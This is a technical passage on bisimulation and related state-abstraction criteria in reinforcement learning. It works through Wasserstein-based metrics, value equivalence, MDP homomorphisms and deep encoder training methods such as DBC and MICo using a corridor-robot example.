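d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ]

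The distance between two states is the maximum, over all actions, of the difference in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between their distributions of next states.

W is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. Each distribution can be pictured as piles of sand on the states, with a total weight of 1. To turn one distribution into the other, sand has to be moved between states. Moving an amount m from state u to state v adds m × d(u, v) to a total, and W is the smallest total possible. When every action has only one possible outcome, all the sand starts in one place and ends in another, so W is the distance between the two next states. With the slippery floor, the blue start has all its sand at the door, while the white start has 0.99 at the door and 0.01 at the start. The plan with the smallest total leaves 0.99 at the door and moves 0.01.

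Since d appears on both sides of its definition, one solves for it iteratively, starting with all distances at 0. Each round calculates the right-hand side for every pair of states and uses the results as the new distances. The old distances enter only through the term that γ multiplies, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The distances converge to a unique solution, called the fixed point, in which two states have distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

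On the original, dry corridor this takes two rounds. In round one all the old distances are 0, so only rewards count. The door with the key is at distance 1 from every other class, and the start with the key is at distance 0 from the class that never gives a reward. In round two, "forward" leads from the start with the key to the door with the key, and leaves the no-reward class where it is. Those destinations were 1 apart after round one, so the distance between the start with the key and the no-reward class becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. For the two classes with a key, "forward" gives a reward difference of 1 and leads from the door to the ended state and from the start to the door, so the distance between them becomes 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A third round changes nothing. "Stay" never sets the distance, because its total is only 0.9 times the distance itself.

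| Pair of classes | Distance | Optimal values | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door with key, no reward | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| Start with key, no reward | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 |
| Door with key, start with key | 1.9 | 1 and 0.9 | 0.1 |

The distance is never smaller than the difference in optimal value:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

Ferns and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose the bound holds with n steps left. Then moving an amount m of sand from u to v changes the average value by at most m × d(u, v), so the average values of the next states differ by at most W. Adding the reward difference gives the bound for n + 1 steps.

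The bound is exact for the two pairs that include the no-reward class. It is very loose for the two classes with a key, whose values differ by 0.1 while the bound is 1.9. Their values are close because the robot at the door gets its reward now and the robot at the start gets it one step later. The metric adds the sizes of the differences, so a reward now in one state cannot offset a later reward in the other.

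An interpreter can measure a network's latent distances to test whether they follow the bisimulation metric or value. Of the three classes, the start and the door with a key will be the furthest apart if the distances follow the bisimulation metric, and the closest together if they follow value.

For the slippery floor, the distance between the blue and white starts with a key is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1.899, or about 0.017, and their values differ by about 0.0009. A small physical difference now gives a small distance, and someone who wants fewer classes can merge states that are close together. Ferns and colleagues show that if every state in a cluster is within ε of a chosen central state, merging the cluster changes a state's optimal value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in this form of the metric. For the two slippery-floor starts, this bound is 0.34, far more than the actual error.

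*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives each of the two terms a weight, for example 1 − γ for rewards and γ for transitions. With γ = 0.9, this only divides the corridor distances by ten, to 0.1, 0.09 and 0.19. The paper also tests a metric that replaces W with the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences in the probability of reaching each bisimulation class. This metric was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute in the paper's experiments. On a grid of 25 cells with a high γ, however, it jumped from merging no states to merging all of them as ε increased.

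In the corridor, with the same weights, the faster-to-compute metric gives the three distances as 0.9, 0.9 and 1, because it treats any two different classes as completely different destinations. The slippery start is also 0.9 away from the dry one, since "stay" leaves the two robots in different classes. This metric is therefore nearly as brittle as the equivalence it was meant to soften. W is slower to compute because it accounts for how different the destinations are, but this also makes its distances useful.

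Even with W, the metric can place two states with equal optimal values far apart. In Castro's example, the best action is a in one state and b in the other. Raising the rewards can make the distance between the states arbitrarily large, because the metric compares a with a and b with b. A later section discusses criteria that match differently labelled actions or compare only values.

### Comparing states under one policy

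The metric takes the maximum over all actions, including terrible ones that the agent would never choose. Castro calls this pessimism, and proposes on-policy bisimulation for cases where only one policy is of interest. For a policy π, average the rewards and transitions over the actions that π would choose:

R^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) r(s, a)

P^π(C | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(C | s, a)

An equivalence relation is an on-policy bisimulation if states in the same class have equal R^π and the same P^π for every class C. The corresponding metric has no maximum:

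d^π(s, t) = |R^π(s) − R^π(t)| + γ × W(P^π(· | s), P^π(· | t))

This distance bounds the difference between the values of s and t under π, and says nothing about their optimal values.

Under the "always stay" policy, the robot in the corridor never moves and never collects a reward. All nine states have an average reward of 0, so merging them into one class satisfies the definition. This merge is correct for this policy because every state has a value of 0 under it.

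| Policy | Door with key to no reward | Start with key to no reward | Door with key to start with key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin-toss row shows how the Wasserstein distance handles probabilities other than 0 and 1. From the door with the key, half the probability goes to the ended state and half stays at the door. From the start with the key, half goes to the door and half stays at the start. The optimal transport plan leaves the half at the door in place and moves the other half from the ended state to the start, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. The average rewards differ by 0.5, so the bisimulation distance is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.37, or about 0.83.

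On-policy bisimulation can separate states that ordinary bisimulation groups together, so it is not always coarser. For example, the two doors are bisimilar when the robot has a key. But if the robot goes forward in blue corridors and stays put in white ones, its average reward differs between the two doors, so on-policy bisimulation separates them.

Which version an interpreter should use depends on how the network chooses actions. A network that only estimates the value of its current policy needs only the on-policy distinctions. A planner that compares "forward" with "stay" has to predict the consequences of an action it may not take. If its latent state kept only the on-policy distinctions for "always stay", it could not represent the reward that "forward" would bring, so it could not determine that it should move.

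### The cost of an exact answer

All these calculations start from known rewards and transition probabilities. When these are given in a table, the exact partition is fairly quick to compute. Ferns and colleagues give a computation time that grows with the number of actions times the cube of the number of states. For the metric, the time grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, because every round requires a Wasserstein calculation for each action and each pair of states. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) also identifies the Wasserstein calculation as the reason the metrics are slow to compute in practice.

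Sampling reduces the need for a complete model. For deterministic MDPs, Castro starts with all distances at 0, samples pairs of transitions with the same action, and raises a distance whenever a sampled pair gives a larger value. The estimates converge to the true metric if sampling can reach every such pair. But the method still stores a distance for each pair of states, almost half a million for an MDP with 1,000 states. Ferns uses sampling to estimate distances between continuous states, such as a robot's positions in a building. Neural approximations, which a later section covers, are not guaranteed to converge to the true metric.

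Allowing a small tolerance makes minimization harder. Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest MDP whose rewards and transitions stay within ε of the original is NP-hard, even when the original is given as a table. (No known method solves NP-hard problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size.) Exact equivalence is transitive, which fixes the classes, but closeness is not. State s can be close to t, and t to u, while s and u are too far apart to merge, so there can be overlapping groups to choose between.

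If ε limits the difference for each destination separately, thousands of tiny differences can add up, and Even-Dar and Mansour construct a case where the best policy for the reduced MDP is arbitrarily bad in the original. Limiting the *sum* of the differences to ε prevents this, and the policy then loses at most 2εV/(1 − γ), where V is the largest possible value. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 200ε, so it guarantees a loss below 1 only when ε is below 0.005.

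Many problems are too large for a table. A factored MDP describes each state with variables, such as position, key and colour, and gives rules for how each variable changes. Thirty yes-or-no variables produce more than a billion states, though the rules may fit on a page. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest bisimulation from such a description is NP-hard when logical formulas over the variables define the blocks, even if the answer is short.

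A common way to avoid this problem is to split the states into more groups than necessary. This makes the reduced MDP larger, but its solution is still optimal for the original. One such method, state-space abstraction, keeps or drops whole variables. In the corridor world, it could drop the wall colour, but it would have to keep position even when the robot has no key, because position matters when the robot has one.

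## Coarser criteria: value, policy and control

A planner can merge bisimilar states, and often other states too, without making its decisions worse. For example, the corridor world could have a tenth state in which the robot stands at a hatch. There, "forward" takes the robot through the hatch, gives an immediate reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while "stay" does nothing. At the start with a key, "forward" is also worth 0.9, and "stay" is worth 0.81 in both states. A planner that needs only the value of each action can therefore treat the two states as one. They are not bisimilar, though, because the immediate reward for "forward" is 0.9 at the hatch and 0 at the start. Their distance under the bisimulation metric is 1.8.

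### From the full model to the best action

Li, Walsh and Littman arranged criteria of this kind in a hierarchy in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates and extends that hierarchy. Most of its levels refer to Q-values. Qπ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and then acting optimally.

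The corridor needs one more state to separate the levels, a closing hatch, which is like the hatch except that "stay" ends the episode with no reward. The last column below gives the number of classes among the resulting eleven states.

| Criterion | What merged states must share | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | The reward and the probability of reaching each class, for every action | 5 |
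| All-policy values | Qπ(s, a) for every policy and action | 5 |
| Optimal Q-values | Q*(s, a) for every action | 4 |
| Best action and its value | An optimal action, and what it is worth | 3 |
| Best action | An optimal action | 1 |

Grouping states by their optimal Q-values merges the ordinary hatch with the state of being at the start with a key. It keeps the closing hatch separate because waiting there is worth 0 instead of 0.81. A planner that never intends to wait can ignore that difference, so grouping by best action and value merges all three states. Grouping by best action alone also ignores whether the agent has a key, since "forward" is optimal everywhere.

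When the agent has no real choice, bisimulation can separate states that have the same value under every policy. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9. Every action in one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, while every action in another gives 0 and leads to a state where every action gives 1 and ends the episode. Every policy has a value of 0.9 in both states, but the rewards arrive at different times. The corridor doesn't show this gap, because a policy that chooses actions by coin toss gives the hatch and the start different values. The definition of all-policy values must also exclude policies that act differently in bisimilar states. Otherwise, a policy that goes forward only in blue corridors would separate bisimilar states, and the list of criteria would no longer run from fine to coarse.

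A planner can average the rewards and transitions of merged states and solve the smaller MDP. Merging the hatch and the start with equal weight gives "forward" an average reward of 0.45, which is wrong in both states, but the computed value is still 0.9. Walsh and colleagues report that planning this way finds an optimal policy under every criterion in the table except the last.

A small addition to the corridor shows how the best-action criterion can fail. Suppose the robot begins outside, at a bench with a key on it. "Stay" picks up the key and takes the robot to the start with it, which is worth 0.81. "Forward" gives a reward of 0.1 and takes the robot to the start without the key, where it will get no further reward. The best action is "stay" at the bench and "forward" everywhere else, so the criterion produces two classes, the bench and the rest. In the merged MDP, both actions at the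 bench lead to the same class and "forward" gives 0.1 more reward, so the planner chooses "forward" and leaves the key behind. The robot can carry out the optimal policy using only these two classes, but a planner can't find that policy from the merged MDP.

Q-learning, which learns by trial and error, gives a similar result. The agent estimates the value of each action in each abstract state, and after every step moves that estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. This converges to an optimal policy under the model, all-policy and optimal-Q criteria. If the abstraction preserves only the best action and its value, the estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. If it preserves only the best action, Q-learning can settle on a bad policy, though Walsh and colleagues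 add that methods that search policies directly may still work.

Their example is a grid whose states also include a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour. The optimal Q-values therefore depend on colour and both coordinates, although changing the colour never helps. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the two coordinates. Preserving the best action alone requires only one, but planning with that single coordinate gives a suboptimal policy.

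### Splitting states only when reward differs

An agent can also build a coarse abstraction by starting with no distinctions and adding them when they prove useful. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, proposed splitting an internal state only when this helps the agent predict utility, meaning future discounted reward. He called such distinctions "utile". The agent then has only as much memory as the task needs, which is less than it would need to model everything it can perceive.

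*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes U-Tree, an algorithm that builds such distinctions into a decision tree. Each leaf is an internal state of the agent, and the tree starts with only one. Below each leaf, the algorithm grows trial branches that divide past experiences by a single feature, such as an object's current distance or the previous action. It then compares the future rewards in the branches using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the reward distributions differ significantly, the branches become permanent.

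U-Tree learned to steer a simulated car through highway traffic. The agent could look at only one lane at a time, so it had to remember what it had seen in the others. The reward was -10 for scraping past a slow truck, -1 for each step spent holding up a fast, honking truck, and 0.1 for clear progress. The task had over 21,000 world states and 2,500 sensor states. Some situations required a memory of three steps, and a table covering every combination of three sensor readings would have more than 15 billion entries. U-Tree's solution had 143 internal states and outperformed a policy an expert had spent two hours writing.

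The same test would work for the robot that carries its key in a closed compartment. The rewards that follow "forward" at the door depend on what an earlier picture showed, so the test would justify splitting U-Tree's door state by that picture. But the agent can only detect differences that its own behaviour reveals. A robot that has always stayed put has earned no reward, so the test would not justify any split.

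### Merging states with relabelled actions

All the criteria so far compare "forward" in one state with "forward" in another. Suppose one corridor has the robot's controls swapped at the start, so that "stay" moves it to the door and "forward" leaves it where it is. For a robot with a key, the bisimulation metric puts this start 1.71 away from the ordinary one, although the two offer the same opportunities.

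An MDP homomorphism, a notion that Ravindran and Barto developed in the early 2000s, can merge them. It consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map gₛ from its actions to abstract actions. For every state s and action a, the abstract MDP must satisfy

r̄(f(s), gₛ(a)) = r(s, a)

P̄(x | f(s), gₛ(a)) = the total probability of moving from s, under a, to states that f maps to x.

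If gₛ leaves the actions unchanged, these are the conditions for bisimulation. At the swapped start, gₛ can exchange the labels, so the two starts become one abstract state. Rosas gives walking as an example. "Advance the free leg" means a right-leg command when the left leg is planted and a left-leg command when the right leg is planted, so an abstraction with matched actions can describe both halves of the stride in the same way.

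A corresponding distance compares each action in one state with the closest action in the other, in both directions, and takes the worst case. The two start states are 0 apart under it. It also handles Castro's example of two states with equal values but different best actions, at least when the actions match up in their effects.

A homomorphism is also coarser than bisimulation, but unlike the value criteria it preserves every reward and transition and discards only the names of the actions. A robot still needs those names, because its motors respond to the actual command. A network that merged the two starts completely would lack the information needed to press the right button. So an interpreter should look for this kind of merging in the part of a network that evaluates a plan, and expect the part that issues commands to have access to the wiring.

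### Value equivalence

A learned model can also be coarse in what it predicts, whether or not it merges any states. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a criterion for models instead of states. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The Bellman update of v is the one-step backup, with v as the value of the next state, averaged over the actions that π would choose:

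(Tπv)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

A model with its own rewards and transitions is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in the set. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that this lets a model ignore parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task, whereas classical approaches to learning a model may spend effort on them.

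Each policy or function added to the sets gives the model more equations to satisfy, so the collection of admissible models can shrink but not grow. For example, including "always forward" among the policies can restrict what a model of the original corridor may predict for "forward" at the blue start with a key.

| Functions the model must update correctly | What it may predict for "forward" |
|---|---|
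| The optimal values | Any reward and destination worth 0.9 together, such as a reward of 0.9 and the end of the episode |
| Also the function that is 0 everywhere | No reward, and a move to the door with the key, in either colour |
| Also the function that is 1 in blue corridors and 0 elsewhere | No reward, and a move to the blue door with the key |

If the model only has to preserve the optimal values, it can turn the start of the corridor into a hatch. The zero function removes future value from the update, so the model must get the immediate reward right. With the last function, the model must keep track of the wall.

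For each state and action, a reward and eight probabilities specify a model of the nine-state corridor, since the nine probabilities sum to 1. That makes nine numbers, so nine suitably chosen functions, tested under both "always forward" and "always stay", rule out every model except the true one. If the functions are all those that take a single value on each bisimulation class, the model must have the right rewards and the right probability of reaching each class, but it can be wrong about how that probability is divided among the states within a class. Bisimulation therefore corresponds to one choice of functions in value equivalence, and smaller sets of functions give coarser criteria.

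The set of policies matters just as much. If it contains only "always forward", the model may predict any reward for "stay", which would mislead a planner that compared the two actions. A weaker criterion than correct updates requires only that the model assign each policy its correct long-run value. A model that turns the start into a hatch gives the correct values of 0.9 for "always forward" and 0 for "always stay". For the coin-tossing policy it gives 0.82 instead of 0.74, so adding that policy rules the model out.

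Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains why MuZero and several related systems work, because these systems learn models by predicting quantities related to value. A later section covers experiments on whether MuZero's learned model meets the criterion in practice.

### Latents learned from costs alone

Linear quadratic Gaussian control is one setting in which researchers can prove what a latent state learned this way contains. In this setting, the hidden state changes linearly with the control signal, the observations are linear functions of the state, Gaussian noise affects both, and the cost is a quadratic function of state and control. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an encoder that learns only from costs, without reconstructing observations.

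The method takes a recent stretch of observations and controls, h, and fits a quadratic function of h to the costs of the next few steps. The fit gives a matrix N, which the method factors as MᵀM. The encoder is z = Mh.

Costs have to be summed over several steps because a single cost may not depend on the whole state. For a damped cart on a spring, the cost might depend on position but not velocity. But velocity changes the next position, so it affects the next cost. The proof assumes that the system is stable and that every direction of the hidden state eventually affects the cost. Under these assumptions, the encoder and the resulting controller come close to the optimal ones, given enough data from a single run with random controls. The number of dimensions can be estimated from N, so it doesn't have to be known beforehand.

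This holds both when the method learns the latent dynamics directly and when, as in MuZero, it learns them by predicting later costs. The proof exposed a weakness in the MuZero-style version. Rotating or reflecting the latent space doesn't change the predicted costs, so the encoder may use one set of axes while the dynamics model, trained only one step ahead, uses another. The predicted costs would still be right, but the latent predictions could not be chained together. Tian, Zhang and colleagues suggest predicting several steps ahead or aligning the axes separately. Comparing the latent states of two networks number by number raises a similar problem.

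The theorem supports the idea that predicting costs can recover a whole state. It is weaker evidence that such training discards what is irrelevant, because its assumptions exclude state variables that never affect the cost, such as the wall colour. The encoder also keeps a distinction that value does not require. A cart one metre to the left of its target, moving left, has the same value as its mirror image on the right. A homomorphism would merge the two by reversing the control, but the linear encoder gives them opposite latent states.

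### What the agent can control

Another approach ignores reward and keeps what the agent can influence. Efroni and colleagues formalised the setting in 2022 as the exogenous block MDP. Each state has a part s that matters for the task and an exogenous part e, such as passing clouds, and the two evolve separately:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(e′ | e)

The reward depends only on s and the action. "Block" means that each observation can come from only one combination of s and e, so an encoder can in principle recover s from a single observation.

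One way to learn such an encoder is to give it two observations from the same run and train it to predict which action the agent took after the first. Clouds don't help predict the action, so the encoder can drop them. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, point out that the guarantee assumes data from an agent that ignores such features. If a robot went forward only on cloudy days, the clouds would help predict its actions, and training would favor keeping them.

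Bastankhah and colleagues study an objective that also chooses the behaviour. An agent's empowerment is the most information that its choice of policy can carry about the state it later reaches, so it is high when many policies have reliably different outcomes. Maximizing empowerment produces two encoders. The forward encoder groups states by what the agent can do next, and the backward encoder groups them by how the agent could have got there. In one maze, two states at the same place with different wall colours share a forward representation. In another example, a door is open or locked by chance, and the agent reaches either state by the same actions. The backward encoder merges the two states, but the forward encoder separates them because an open door leads to more places. Under assumptions about coverage, the researchers prove that the representations keep every feature relevant to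 control, and describe the result as a counterpart of bisimulation that does not depend on reward.

A criterion based on control alone can miss a traffic light. A driver can't affect the light, and a red light doesn't physically stop the car, so the driver can reach the same places whatever its colour. An encoder that keeps only what the driver can influence therefore doesn't need to represent it. But driving through a red light brings a penalty, so the reward for "forward" depends on the colour, and bisimulation distinguishes red from green. If a red light also lowered a barrier, it would change where the driver could go, and a control criterion would keep it too. The exogenous block MDP can include an ordinary light in s, since its definition doesn't require the agent's actions to affect every part of s, but whoever specifies s has to know about the penalty to include the light.

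A control criterion can also keep distinctions that bisimulation drops. A robot without a key can still walk to the door, so it controls its position, and a control criterion keeps position even though no reward depends on it. This could be useful if the task changes later. But a planner trained only to open doors has no need to represent position when it has no key, so the control criterion is too fine as a prediction of what that planner represents. It is also too coarse wherever there are traffic lights, because it drops them even though the robot has to respond to them.

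### Agents with limited capacity

A small planner may lack the memory to use every distinction that would help with its task. Nixon (2026), in *The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction*, adapts the equivalence of strings under a finite automaton to agents that see only observations and can store only a few internal states. For a given memory limit and number of steps, two histories are equivalent if every controller within those limits would produce the same probabilities of future observations after either one. Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives a unique smallest abstraction for that class of controllers.

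In the closed compartment example, whether histories with and without a key can be distinguished depends on how many steps remain. With one step left, a robot at the start cannot do anything that reveals whether it has a key. With two steps left, it can go forward twice and see whether the episode ends.

A definition of a small controller should specify whether it has a clock. A controller with one internal state can listen at the first step and open a door at the second if it has a clock, but must do the same thing at both steps if it doesn't. Nixon's exact results are for controllers with a clock, and the larger experiments use a simpler class without one.

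The equivalence also concerns observations, not rewards. A robot that can see the wall will predict blue pictures in a blue corridor, so the criterion keeps the colour even though it is useless. The guarantee that merging loses nothing applies only to goals that depend on what the agent sees and does. In the Tiger problem, a standard test, the agent opens one of two doors and receives a penalty of 100 if the tiger is behind it. The penalty depends on the tiger's hidden location, and for penalties of this kind Nixon has only an approximate bound, which he calls vacuous in this case.

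Rosas limits the amount of information instead of the type of controller. Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, identifies the encoding with the least distortion for a given number of bits. Rosas measures distortion with a bisimulation-based distance between state-action pairs, and encodes states and actions with separate information limits. The method recovers bisimulation and MDP homomorphisms when no distortion is allowed and the encoder is deterministic. Under tighter information limits, it merges the states and actions that can be combined with the least distortion.

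Which distinction an encoder should drop first depends on how harm is measured. Suppose an encoder for the original corridor has room for only two abstract states, and all nine states are equally common. Under the bisimulation metric, merging the start with a key into the no-reward class gives the smallest average error, 0.2, compared with 0.42 for merging it with the door with a key. If harm is instead measured as error in optimal value, merging those two key states gives an average error of only 0.02. The two criteria therefore make opposite predictions about a network with limited capacity. A network that minimizes error under the metric would fail to represent the key at the start, while one that minimizes value error would fail to represent position.

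Rosas also proves that, for value functions of the kind the distance covers, the largest error is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where the learning error measures how far the agent still is from solving its simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures the damage from simplifying it. This suggests starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it once the learning error falls below the abstraction error. In small tabular problems the method reached near-optimal performance with much of the state and action information removed. A network trained like this might lack a distinction simply because it hadn't yet reached the point of needing it.

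### A common form

Researchers developed these definitions separately, often with nearly the same proof. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, derive many of them from one construction. A system is a set of states and a description of what one step does, including what the system outputs. An abstraction preserves the dynamics if taking a step and then abstracting gives the same result as abstracting and then taking a step, and if the outputs agree. Such a map is called a coalgebra homomorphism. If the only output is the reward, these are essentially the conditions for bisimulation. If the output also includes the camera picture, the abstraction has to keep the wall colour.

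Zhang, Luo and Baltieri prove that value functions, safety conditions, bisimulation relations and metrics carry over between the original system and its abstraction when they can be built from single steps in this way. Fixing a policy turns the environment into a system without inputs, and an abstraction that was valid before remains valid. Their policies choose actions from outputs, which the abstraction preserves, so a policy cannot treat merged states differently. Their definition of a policy therefore rules out the robot that goes forward only in blue corridors, unless colour is an output.

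Value equivalence requires less than bisimulation does, and an MDP homomorphism changes the system's inputs by renaming its actions, so both need separate treatment. Researchers interpreting a planner should therefore write down its inputs and outputs before choosing a criterion.

### Matching the criterion to the planner

| Kind of planner | Criterion that fits | A difference it can drop |
|---|---|---|
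| Outputs an action without estimating values | Best action | Whether the corridor robot has a key |
| Ranks actions by their long-run value | Optimal Q-values | The start with a key or the hatch |
| Searches with a model to estimate values | Value equivalence, for the policies and functions it uses | Anything those functions ignore |
| Predicts the reward of each step for any action | Bisimulation | Wall colour, and position without a key |
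| Acts in mirrored or relabelled situations | MDP homomorphism | Left or right, where it evaluates plans |
| Prepares for goals not yet chosen | Controllable state, plus outside events that could affect reward | Passing clouds |
| Has little memory or few steps left | Bounded-interaction equivalence or rate-distortion | Whatever it has no room to use |

Several rows can apply to one network. If one output picks actions and another estimates their values from the same latent state, that state has to satisfy the finer of the two criteria, although each output may use only part of the state.

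MuZero is known as a value-based planner, but it is harder to classify because it also predicts rewards. In a deterministic environment, two states are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions yields the same sequence of rewards from both. A network that predicted all those rewards correctly could not merge the start of the corridor with the hatch, even though their values are equal. But MuZero is trained to predict only a few steps ahead, along action sequences it actually played, so its latent states could be coarser than bisimulation without raising the training loss.

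## Training encoders to follow bisimulation

Nobody has a table of rewards and transition probabilities for a robot that sees through a camera, but the robot can store its past transitions in a replay buffer. Each transition consists of an observation, the action the robot took, the reward and the next observation. Researchers use such data to train encoders whose latent states approximately follow bisimulation.

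### From a metric to a loss

Take two transitions from the buffer, with observations x₁ and x₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂. The encoder φ turns the observations into latent states, and a dynamics model uses these and the two actions to predict the next latent states, z₁′ and z₂′. The metric loss is

loss = ( ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ‖z₁′ − z₂′‖ )²

The first term is the current distance between the two latent states. The other two terms make up the target: the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predicted next states. Training usually holds the next-state term fixed while adjusting the encoder, so each update resembles one round of the iteration that computes the exact metric.

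Suppose the corridor robot has a key and always goes forward, and an untrained encoder puts the blue and white doors 0.4 apart. "Forward" gives a reward of 1 at both doors and ends the episode, so the target distance between them is 0. The target distance between the blue and white starts is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 at first. Once training has merged the doors, this target also falls to 0, and the encoder stops representing wall colour.

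After perfect training, the three remaining classes fit on a line. The start with a key is at −0.9, the no-reward class at 0 and the door with a key at 1. The distances between them equal their distances under the bisimulation metric. An interpreter who expected separate numbers for position and the key would find a single number that mixes the two.

### What each method approximates

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, describe the main methods in a common form.

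| Method | What it trains the latent state to do | How it compares next states |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP (2019) | Predict the reward and the next latent state | It has no metric loss |
| Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC (2020) | Also match the on-policy metric | A formula for two Gaussian predictions |
| MICo (2021) | Match a sampled relative of that metric | The distance between two observed next states |
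| SimSR (2022) | Match a similar distance, measured by angle | The distance between two samples from a learned model |

DBC avoids the expensive Wasserstein calculation by assuming that each predicted next state follows a bell curve in every dimension. For two such predictions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, a related distance called the 2-Wasserstein distance has the simple formula

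√( ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖σ₁ − σ₂‖² )

MICo needs no dynamics model. It takes one next state from each of two transitions and measures the distance between them, treating the two outcomes as independent. When outcomes are random, a state can therefore be a nonzero distance from itself. If the corridor robot tosses a coin at the door, two independent tosses often differ, so the door with a key is about 0.53 away from itself. The blue and white doors are also 0.53 apart, so the difference in colour adds no distance. MICo's formula for latent distance includes the lengths of the two vectors, which can account for the 0.53 even if both doors have the same latent state.

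SimSR measures the distance between two latent vectors as one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so every vector is at distance 0 from itself, but no distance can exceed 2. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, bisimulation distances can reach 10, and Luo and colleagues point out that no encoder can then reproduce them all.

Sampled rewards cause another error. Under the coin-toss policy, both doors have an average reward of 0.5, yet two sampled rewards differ half the time, so the average sampled difference is 0.5 instead of 0. A 2022 method called RAP corrects this by estimating the variance of the rewards and subtracting it.

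### Exploding and collapsing latent states

The target in the metric loss depends on the network's own predictions, so errors can compound. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the dynamics model predicts next states 1.2 times as far apart as the current ones, each round multiplies the distances by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, and they grow without limit. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, call this embedding explosion. They observed it when they trained DBC to balance a pole on a cart with the range of rewarded angles reduced to 1% of its usual size.

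Their remedy uses the fact that exact bisimulation distances cannot exceed

(largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

They shorten any latent vector, observed or predicted, that is longer than half this limit, so no two latent states can be further apart than the metric allows. With this constraint, training stayed stable and the agent reached the maximum return on the same task.

Collapse is harder to prevent, because the on-policy metric can require it. The largest distance under this metric is at most the largest difference in average reward *under the current policy*, divided by 1 − γ. For an agent that has not yet found any reward, such as the corridor robot that always stays put, this difference is 0, so the correct on-policy distance between any two states is also 0. If the robot's encoder follows the metric and merges all states, its policy receives the same latent state everywhere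 and cannot learn to go forward only where that helps.

To keep the states apart, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong reward the agent for reaching states that its dynamics model predicts badly, and train the latent states so that the action taken between two consecutive observations can be predicted from them. In a task where a weak car must rock its way up a hill, with irrelevant numbers added to the observation, every method without the extra reward stayed near a return of zero. DBC with the extra reward was unstable, and the agent succeeded only when they also limited the norm of the latent vectors.

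These additions change which distinctions the encoder keeps. To reveal the last action, a latent state may have to encode a robot's position even when the robot has no key, although bisimulation discards the position in that case. A reward for surprise can separate two bisimilar states if the agent has seen one of them more often.

In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace observed rewards in the metric with samples from a reward predictor that always has some variance. They prove that distances stay above zero on average even where every reward is zero. But if the predictor's mean and variance are the same everywhere, the noise adds the same distance to every pair, so it prevents collapse without helping to determine which states should be apart. Liang and colleagues suggest, but don't test separately, that the predictor may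 also generalize from a few early rewards, which would give the distances some relation to the task.

### Noise that the policy responds to

These methods are attractive in practice mainly because they should make an encoder ignore exogenous noise, such as a video playing behind a robot. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric ignores such noise. The iteration starts with all distances at 0. Suppose that after some round, any two observations that differ only in noise are still at distance 0. Their rewards are equal for every action, and their next task-relevant states have the same probabilities, so a transport plan can pair next observations that again differ only in noise. Each of these pairs is at distance 0, so the original two observations stay at distance 0 after the next round.

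The proof depends on comparing the same action in both states, but the on-policy metric compares what the policy does in each. The proof therefore applies to this metric only if the policy ignores the noise, and even an optimal policy may not ignore it. Suppose that "stay" at the corridor start now opens a hatch, gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the episode. For a robot with a key, "forward" is also worth 0.9, so a policy that goes forward in blue corridors and takes the hatch in white ones is optimal. Under this policy, the blue start gives an immediate reward of 0 and leads to the door, while the white start gives 0.9 and ends the episode. Their on-policy distance is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, so an encoder that follows this metric has to represent the wall colour.

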